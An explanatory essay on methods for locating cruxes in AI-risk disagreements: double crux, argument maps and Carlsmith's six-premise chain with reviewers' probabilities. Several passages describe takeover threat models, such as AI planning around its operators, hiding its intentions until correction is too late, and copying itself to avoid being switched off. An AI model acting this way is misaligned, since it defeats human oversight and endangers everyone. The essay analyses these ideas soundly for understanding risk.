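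CFAR's instructors partly agreed. They replied that telling people to be open-minded doesn't work, but asking them to look for a crux somehow makes them behave that way. They also said they had wanted double crux to be something they could explain in an hour that would give beginners a fraction of an experienced philosopher's skills, and had never meant it to replace those skills.

One workshop included a rough comparison. Half the participants learned double crux, while the other half learned how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But nobody had told the second group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, so that step alone might explain the difference.

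CFAR also collected ratings from 124 participants who had each spent about 20 minutes trying the technique with a partner. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux. One instructor had said that the technique would be highly valuable if people could find a double crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and hardly worth pursuing at 10% to 25%. The result falls in the higher range, but the participants chose their own topics, had staff on hand to help, and judged their own success, and some may have paid thousands of dollars to attend.

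The same ratings partly support the doubters. People who found a double crux rated the value of their conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and those who didn't rated it at 7.6, so people apparently got most of the value without finding one.

Sabien wrote in the handbook that double crux "has yet to receive formal study", and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of it on people since.

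The nearest thing to a test of double crux is an experiment on AI models, reported in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 hard exam questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. A weaker model read the strong models' discussion of each question and then chose an answer. In ordinary debates, each strong model had to defend its original answer throughout. In the alternative, both looked for the crux of their disagreement and could switch sides. The weaker model chose correctly 62.1% of the time after the crux discussions and 49.2% after the debates.

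The debaters couldn't concede, so the improvement might come entirely from letting models change their minds, and the objection that cooperation explains the benefit of looking for cruxes still stands. The weaker model was right 57% of the time when it just read separate arguments from the two strong models, and always trusting the more accurate model of each pair would have given 64.6%. The strong models also reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the weaker model nearly always accepted what they agreed on, so it had almost no chance of noticing when they agreed on a wrong answer.

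Outside CFAR's workshops, the technique has spread slowly. *some thoughts on double crux* reports that it was useful with partners who already knew it, but doubts that any of the friends who were taught it over a three-day event took it up. In January 2024, *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduced a chatbot to guide two people through the steps on Slack or Discord. Its makers shut down the hosted version in May 2025.

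CFAR staff have said double crux works best when two people with similar goals have to decide what to do, such as founders choosing what their startup should work on. Most of the complete resolutions one instructor could recall were between CFAR staff. CFAR still hoped double crux would help with subjects like existential risk, where people often have different goals and can't check the answer.

### The 2021 conversations

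The participants in the best-known long exchanges about AI risk were often looking for a double crux, though they didn't follow CFAR's steps. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of written conversations between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, and researchers who are less pessimistic.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought AI systems might do very useful scientific work, including work on alignment, before they became dangerously goal-directed. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to plan solutions to such hard problems would also be good at planning ways around its operators. This looked like a usable crux for a while, but Yudkowsky's confidence came from very general ideas about what planning and goal-seeking involve, and Ngo wanted to know what those ideas had successfully predicted in advance.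 Yudkowsky compared them to the laws of physics, which let people rule out a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its design. The conversation then turned to how much anyone should trust an abstract theory with few tested predictions. This is close to what the early critic of double crux had predicted, although Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on far more than a believer and a skeptic would.

The conversations with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, were mostly about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, with each system only somewhat better than the last. In an earlier essay, he had predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, possibly with little economic warning. This is a clear disagreement, and it bears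 directly on whether people would have time to notice and fix failures.

But they had trouble turning it into a bet because they expected many of the same things to happen in the meantime. One of the few forecasts they managed to compare was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI did so in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky by about two to one, but only as a forecaster of AI's progress in mathematics. Someone could easily have been wrong about the Olympiad and right that the economy will change gradually.

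### The 2025 joint article

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they failed.

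Carlini then drafted an article that both sets of authors revised until they could all sign it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement. Some are forecasts, such as that AI might soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks and yet, even in 2029, fail at something as simple as booking a flight on an ordinary website. On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

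The first two points are the closest to a double crux. Both concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. The article does well by Sabien's standard, which is that both sides accept the same if-then statements. Much of the apparent disagreement between two views of AI became a dispute about whether strong AGI is coming soon.

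They didn't settle that dispute. The three *AI 2027* authors who took part gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They expected developers to need a long process of trying systems in the real world and learning from the results, which would limit the pace. The two sides also differed on what would keep such a system safe. The *AI 2027* authors thought solving alignment was essential because other controls would fail as AI became superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on those other controls.

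Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into much the same problem in 2021. In both cases, the two sides expected similar things until AI becomes very capable, and disagreed mostly about what happens after that. A conversation can reveal this, but it can't provide early evidence if both sides make the same early predictions.

The Asterisk article contains one good candidate for an earlier test. A footnote quotes another essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again. *AI 2027* depends heavily on the same development, so its forecast would presumably look weaker if automated research failed to speed up progress. The article doesn't say how much either side would change its view. Its authors said they were still working together on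 measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

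## Drawing the argument as a map

An argument map is a diagram of claims joined by lines that show which claims support or attack others. A reader can use it to find a claim they reject and see what else depends on it. Without a map, readers of the long exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo have to work out these connections themselves.

### The notation

Maps usually have the conclusion at the top and the reasons for it underneath. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) describe conventions they taught to students at Princeton. A reason can contain several claims, and the mapper groups them under one bracket if each needs the others to support the conclusion. Claims that support the conclusion independently get separate brackets. An objection is a claim, or a group of claims, that should lower the reader's confidence in whatever it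 attacks. A dashed border marks an unstated premise that the argument needs.

Here is a short argument to map:

> Companies will build AI systems that plan better than any person, and they won't know how to give those systems the goals they intend. So people will lose control of the future to AI. They could lose control even if AI is obedient, because companies that let it make every decision will drive the others out of business. You might say we can always switch a bad system off, but by then it will have copied itself to other computers.

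In words, the map looks like this:

- People will lose control of the future to AI.
  - *Because:*
    - Companies will build AI systems that plan better than any person.
    - Companies won't know how to give those systems the goals they intend.
    - (Unstated) A system that plans better than people and has other goals will take control from them.
      - *However:* People can switch a bad system off.
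        - *However:* By then it will have copied itself to other computers.
  - *Because:*
    - Companies that let obedient AI make every decision will drive the others out of business.
    - (Unstated) Governments won't prevent this.

To find an unstated premise, you can ask whether someone could accept everything in the text and still reject the conclusion. For example, someone might expect AI to plan brilliantly and have unintended goals, but not to seek power. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what such a system would do.

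The map shows that the off switch answers only the first reason. A skeptic who relies on it still has to explain why companies won't hand over control voluntarily. The map also helps find cruxes. Suppose someone believes both reasons and thinks either would be enough. Learning that alignment is easy wouldn't change their conclusion, because the second reason would still stand. They have a conjunctive crux, meaning they would have to give up at least one premise from each reason to change their mind.

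Mapping a text is hard even for philosophers, as van Gelder notes in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015). Unstated premises are especially hard because the mapper has to decide how strong to make them. The person who wrote the argument above might believe only that a system with the wrong goals would have a decent chance of taking control. If the mapper writes that it "will" take control, a skeptic can refute a claim that the person never made.

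### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a map of the debate among people who already worked on AI alignment. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) uses a different notation from the one above. Many of its boxes contain hypotheses phrased as questions, and others contain arguments, scenarios or research approaches. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the questions to what each answer favors. The arrows stand for evidence or loose connections, not logical proof, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow an arrow if they disagreed with the reasoning written beside it.

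One question is whether the first AGI will be best understood as a single agent that pursues its goals without limit. Cottier and Shah thought this was a strong crux for what kind of safety research people favor. If so, a dangerous system might hide its intentions until it is too late to correct, which gives researchers reason to want something close to a proof of alignment. Cottier and Shah associated this worry about hidden failures mostly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If not, superhuman abilities might come from a large collection of specialized AI services, and researchers could rely more on correcting mistakes as they go. Others would defer the question because they think nobody understands agency well enough to answer it.

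Another question is whether current machine learning methods will scale up to human-level AI. People who think they will have a reason to work on the safety of today's systems, and people who are unsure have a reason to prefer basic research into how intelligence works. But someone might expect the methods to scale and still choose basic research, because they think alignment needs deeper insights than building a capable system does. The diagram helps locate the reason when two researchers agree about where AI is heading but disagree about what to work on.

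Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. One was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Another was that people will use AI in settings where mistakes could be catastrophic. Skeptics outside the field may reject either premise, so the diagram shows disputes among safety researchers better than disputes with outsiders.

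One reader noticed that the diagram also omitted deliberate misuse, when AGI will arrive, and whether AI developers will be careful by default. The last omission is odd because that question seems to be a crux for Shah, one of the two people who made the diagram. According to the reader, Shah had told AI Impacts that developers would probably fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. One of the two replied that it looked like a real crux and that personal interest had partly determined the diagram's scope.

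When asked about a missing arrow, the same person said the connection wasn't strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". This is a sensible way to keep a diagram readable, but nobody else can tell whether an arrow is missing because there is no connection or because there was no space. In October 2021 another reader tried to use the diagram to analyze technology companies and found several missing arrows. For example, no arrow led from specialized AI services to correcting mistakes as we go, although good tools would presumably help people do that.

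This reader also asked whether anyone still used the 2019 version. By then, other researchers had begun to expand it into a quantitative model, and parts of it have since gone out of date. One of its questions is whether AI systems will continue to generally lack broad capabilities. General-purpose language models now have them, so a reader would have to rewrite the question before answering it.

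### Maps extracted by language models

Language models can map far more text than people can. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used three models in *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026) to map what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models first summarized each guest's views, then split them into conclusions and premises. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

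The models sorted premises into five types:

- factual: something is or was the case
- forecast: something will happen
- causal: one thing leads to another
- definitional: what a word means or what counts as an example of it
- evaluative: something is good or bad

Koçak and colleagues found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, typically supported by four to seven premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the models flagged at least one premise as unstated by the guest. Guests usually stated their facts and forecasts, but the models supplied about 40% of the definitional and evaluative premises. The researchers suggest that people leave these premises out because they consider them obvious.

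On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as contradictory, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was only 37% on AI and jobs and 26% on AI and human relationships, so many apparent opponents in those two debates were talking about different things.

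The models searched each contradictory pair for divergences, which are points where the two arguments contain incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and otherwise it is a root divergence. The table shows how common each type of premise was in the arguments about existential risk and how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

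| Type | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why, and rarely about values. But these thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions by guests on one podcast, so the sample is much smaller than the number of pairs suggests. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this when they estimated the gap between the two causal figures at 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 17.

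### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One of the pairs illustrates the models' output. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the podcast that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, which would let developers add guardrails along the way. He also argued that good AI systems could fight any that went rogue. Roman Yampolskiy, who compiled the list of skeptics' objections described earlier, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and that a single failure might leave nobody to fix it.

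The models found seven divergences, of which three were roots:

- Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people can recover from failures? (causal)
- Have people always found countermeasures to new technology in a way that applies to risks with no second chance? (factual)

The other four derived from the first. One of these was whether AI is more like a turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades, or like a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the whole disagreement comes down to three questions that can be researched and isn't a clash of values, since both men consider extinction unacceptable.

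This is a useful summary, but some of the models' judgments are doubtful. The first root sets LeCun's forecast of gradual progress against Yampolskiy's forecast that AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself and interact with malicious people, but a person could easily believe both. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that progress will be gradual, the derivative disputes might remain, because slow progress doesn't make it easier to keep software free of bugs for a century. The second and third roots may be one dispute counted twice, since both set a reason for LeCun's optimism against the claim that there is no second chance.

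The two conclusions may not contradict each other. LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but people manage many risks without a guarantee. Their real disagreement may be about how much safety is enough when a failure could kill everyone. That would partly be a question of values, but the models listed no evaluative divergence for this pair.

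A root divergence is also only a candidate crux. The models check whether settling it would remove other divergences, not whether it would change either speaker's conclusion. Someone could ask the speakers whether it would change theirs.

To check the models' work, Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students map 30 randomly chosen summaries and then review the models' maps of the same summaries. In the November 2025 output, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and both reported that the models had missed arguments. In the June 2026 output, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

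But the students compared the maps with the models' own summaries, not with the podcast itself. They also checked only the extraction of arguments, not the search for divergences, where the models agreed less. On existential risk, the two models that worked separately found the same conflict in the same place 60% of the time. In 72.5% of cases, both matched the final decision on whether a divergence was a root. The finding that causal claims and forecasts cause most of the disagreement would probably hold despite some mistakes of this kind, but the map of any particular pair needs a human check, preferably by the speakers.

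That is especially true of unstated premises. The models fill these in on the assumption that the speaker's argument is coherent. If it isn't, the map may attribute to the speaker a premise they have never considered or would reject.

### Trials in teaching and group discussion

Most of the experimental evidence on argument mapping comes from university teaching. Van Gelder, who helped develop mapping software, pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that used mapping to teach critical thinking. Students' scores rose by an average of about 0.7 standard deviations between tests taken before and after the course. In the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively, the average gain was 0.85. Van Gelder cites gains of about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different students taking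 different tests, and at that time nobody had run a large randomized trial.

Cullen and colleagues compared 105 first-year students at Princeton, who took a seminar between 2013 and 2017 in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers, with 56 students who didn't take it. On logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the seminar students improved by 2.6 correct answers on average and the comparison group by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored a sample of essays, and the seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

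The diagrams may not explain all of the improvement. Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. The seminar students also spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback, while the others had no special training in analyzing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the maps and the teaching. One of them, Eva van der Brugge, concluded in a doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (van der Brugge, 2018), that mapping probably works because of how it supports teaching.

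The wider literature is not much stronger. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies in higher education, found that 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers mostly measured test scores, the quality of students' maps, or essays. These measures show whether someone can follow or construct an argument, but two people who follow the same argument can still disagree about whether its premises are true. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study were mostly superforecasters, who presumably reason well already, yet their disagreement with the concerned group remained large.

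Trials with groups come closer to a real dispute. In *The Medium is the Message*, Klein (2025) randomly assigned more than 800 people to discuss newspaper articles either on an ordinary forum or on the Deliberatorium, a platform where users add questions, answers and arguments to a shared map. Software rated each post's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.19 on the forum and 0.14 on the map. Posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum. Klein suggests that forum users become more extreme to get attention, while a map keeps every point visible beside the others on the same question. But the software is crude. It gave a sarcastic remark about someone's expertise a very low score and a sympathetic comment about an insult a high one. The trial also didn't measure whether participants came to agree.

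An earlier experiment compared the same two formats among supporters of Italy's Democratic Party discussing electoral reform. In *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2017), the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and its users thought they had collaborated better. Map users made fewer self-referential arguments and viewed and rated other people's posts more. Klein, Spada and Paulson, apparently describing the same experiment, report that the map was less intuitive but led to more interactions and a more respectful tone. The two accounts may be compatible if "interactions" includes viewing and rating. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the experiment had ten moderators, so a shared map may take a lot of work to run.

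### Structure without weight

People who agree on a map can still disagree about how likely its conclusion is. Nora and Sam could accept the same map of their argument about losing control of AI, even though Nora thinks the conclusion is 60% likely and Sam thinks it is 5% likely. Cullen and colleagues let students draw thicker lines for stronger evidence, but the thickness of a line doesn't show how much the evidence should change someone's confidence in the conclusion.

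Adding more boxes doesn't solve this, and it soon makes a map too large to use. Koçak and colleagues tried to condense the podcast debate by grouping together arguments that told the same causal story. They still had 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic stories on existential risk alone. Anyone who wants a one-page map has to leave most of these out, and their choice may reflect what they already think is important.

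Readers can also misjudge an argument by its size. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. The longer argument looks better supported on a map, and it may well be if its premises are independent reasons. But if the conclusion needs every premise, each extra one is another way for the argument to fail, and the less likely that premise is to be true, the more it weakens the argument.

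## Splitting the case for catastrophe into premises with probabilities

A premise chain is an argument split into steps, each with a probability on the supposition that the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all the steps hold. With three steps, the calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

A chain supplies the numbers that an argument map lacks, but only for claims that the conclusion needs together.

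### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known premise chain about AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, April 2021). It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered only what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

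| Short name | Premise, supposing the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek unintended power than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
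| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%. The two 40% figures lower the total the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith thought it would be hard to build a system that never seeks unintended power, because developers select systems for good behavior without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But a dangerous system also has to look safe enough to deploy, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many that weren't actively hiding their intentions. On disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. People might well get the problem under control after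 that much damage but before losing everything.

Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact total. It ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he announced only the new total, so readers couldn't tell which premises had changed.

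### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy invited other people to review a draft and estimate the same premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the results. In 2023, Carlsmith added the median estimates of 21 superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
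|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
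| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Two more reviewers don't fit the table. An anonymous academic gave an overall figure below 0.001% but skipped a premise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute merged several premises and gave a figure above 77%.

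People can give the same overall probability of catastrophe for almost opposite reasons, and asking only for that total would miss the disagreement. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought it 90% likely that nobody would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but nearly certain that such systems would do enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer thought such systems very likely, but put a 90% chance on people preventing that kind of damage.

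The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their overall probability of catastrophe was still much lower because they thought people would probably prevent great damage and would almost certainly avoid losing control permanently. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. This last premise is largely a question of values. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave it 50%, suggested that AI systems might have only subtly different values from ours, or even better ones.

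Most of the individual figures are from 2021, long before today's AI agents existed, so the lower timeline estimates would probably be higher now.

### Finding the steps that cause the gap

Suppose a reviewer, Ruth, gives the six premises 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 95%. Their product is about 39%, 7.7 times Carlsmith's total. To find out which premises matter, we could put one of Ruth's answers into Carlsmith's chain and see how far the total rises. Ruth's 80% for alignment difficulty would raise the total from 5% to 10%. But if we had already replaced the other five answers with Ruth's, the same change would raise it from 20% to 39%, so the premise would look about four times as important just because we changed it last.

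In both cases, though, the replacement doubles the total. The ratio between two people's totals is the product of the ratios at each step, so the logarithms of those ratios add up:

log(39.4/5.14) = log(90/65) + log(90/80) + log(80/40) + log(80/65) + log(80/40) + log(95/95)

Any base will do, but with base 2 the answers are numbers of doublings:

2.94 = 0.47 + 0.17 + 1 + 0.30 + 1 + 0

Dividing each number by 2.94 gives that premise's share of the gap. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 34%, timelines for 16%, high-impact failures for 10% and incentives for 6%. Ruth and Carlsmith could ignore the last premise and spend most of their time on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where they differ by a factor of two.

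The table below applies the same calculation to the real reviewers. It gives each premise's share of the gap between a reviewer and Carlsmith, using the product of the reviewer's six answers as their total. A negative share means that the disagreement on that premise is in the opposite direction to the overall gap and makes it smaller.

| Compared with Carlsmith | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
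|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (invented) | 16% | 6% | 34% | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| Kokotajlo | 8% | 6% | 29% | 15% | 40% | 1% |
| Thorstad | −1% | 11% | 48% | 6% | 35% | 0% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0% | 39% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 28% |
| Superforecasters | −6% | −4% | −12% | 30% | 65% | 27% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the philosopher David Thorstad are at opposite ends of the range of estimates, but both differ from Carlsmith mostly on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Aschenbrenner and the superforecasters reach much lower totals than Carlsmith, even though they are no more optimistic about alignment. Persuading them that alignment is hard would therefore narrow the gap much less than persuading them that people would fail to recover from serious accidents.

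A premise with a large share of the gap is a good candidate for a crux, but someone still has to check whether it is one. If Carlsmith became certain that alignment would be hard in the sense of his third premise, his total would rise from 5% to 13%. If he became certain that it wouldn't be, only the risk from scenarios outside the chain would remain. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that any of the premises was false, at least about the next half-century, so each seems to be a crux for him in at least one direction.

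The shares can also mislead when people interpret a premise differently. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because the definitions differ, but the gap is surprisingly large. Some superforecasters may have pictured much weaker systems than Carlsmith did.

A disagreement may also show up in a different premise from the one that causes it. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Someone who believes this will put the probability of disempowerment, given high-impact failures, close to 100%. Their disagreement with Carlsmith then appears to be about disempowerment, although the underlying dispute is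 about how abruptly AI's abilities will grow, much as it was between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this argument and said he was considering revising the disempowerment figure. Raising it from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the overall probability to 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also thought that splitting the argument into six steps had made Carlsmith's answer too low. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the prediction-market odds were 74%.

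Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake partly because they don't imagine the earlier stages vividly enough. If Trump had already got through four stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so the remaining stages should look easier. People also forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can list more stages.

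*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between a fictional optimist and pessimist, gives a numerical example. Suppose a claim's correct probability is 90%, and someone splits it into 24 steps that all have to hold. If they give each step 95%, which sounds confident, they end up with 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each step 99.6% on average, and most people would feel reckless doing that 24 times in a row.

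Similarly, someone who wants to sound reasonably unsure might give every step about 50%. Soares pointed out that the conclusion then gets a probability of 1.6% in a six-step argument and 12.5% in a three-step one, whatever the argument is about. He worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between the two, mostly reflected the method. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he was watching for the problem. He thought both figures were too low.

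Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gave about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. The other reviewers' answers are better evidence. Ben Garfinkel said in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he was surprised his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have expected a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and attributed the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, and their overall figure was 1%, although the product of medians needn't match the median of people's overall estimates.

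In all three cases, the chain of premises gave a lower probability than the overall judgment. But the overall judgment may be the one that's wrong, because people are known to overestimate how likely detailed stories are, and a vivid picture of an AI takeover makes it easy to forget how many things have to happen first.

Carlsmith made roughly this point in reply, noting that some predictions do need many things to go a certain way. His example was the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to split up such a prediction would only hide how unlikely it is. A reader of the dialogue added that the multiplication rule is true, so if the total is wrong, somebody either used the wrong conditional probabilities or treated an optional step as necessary.

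The case against the method also depends heavily on one forecast, which Yudkowsky chose after it had gone badly. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He wanted to see more examples of people using the approach before anyone called it a fallacy. According to one commenter, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the approach all the time.

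Even so, conditioning each step on all the earlier ones is very hard when the list is long. Another commenter pointed out that if Kaufman's first steps went well, cryonics would probably have become popular and successful, which would improve the odds at most of the later steps. Few people could keep adjusting for this across about 30 steps. The safest approach is probably to use a short chain, estimate the total separately, and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

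### Whether doom or survival needs everything to go right

Soares also objects that Carlsmith applied the method to only one side. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires all six premises, so people are safe if any one of them fails. But Soares could just as easily start from what survival requires. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%.

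The estimate can depend almost entirely on whether the premises are steps toward catastrophe or toward survival. Someone who gives 50% to each of six steps required for catastrophe gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. If the six steps are required for survival instead, the same cautious answers give a 98.4% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways for things to go well, but this doesn't remove the problem, because any one item on the list is still enough for safety.

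Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three of Soares's conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If there is a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the chance of catastrophe drops from 77.5% to 62%.

Carlsmith also argued that nearly any story of an AI takeover has to include his premises. That is certainly true of the premise about disempowerment. The premise about a trillion dollars of damage is less clearly required, since people might hand over power voluntarily without any disaster along the way, a possibility Ben Levinstein raised in his review. But Carlsmith's premises still seem closer to real requirements than Soares's do.

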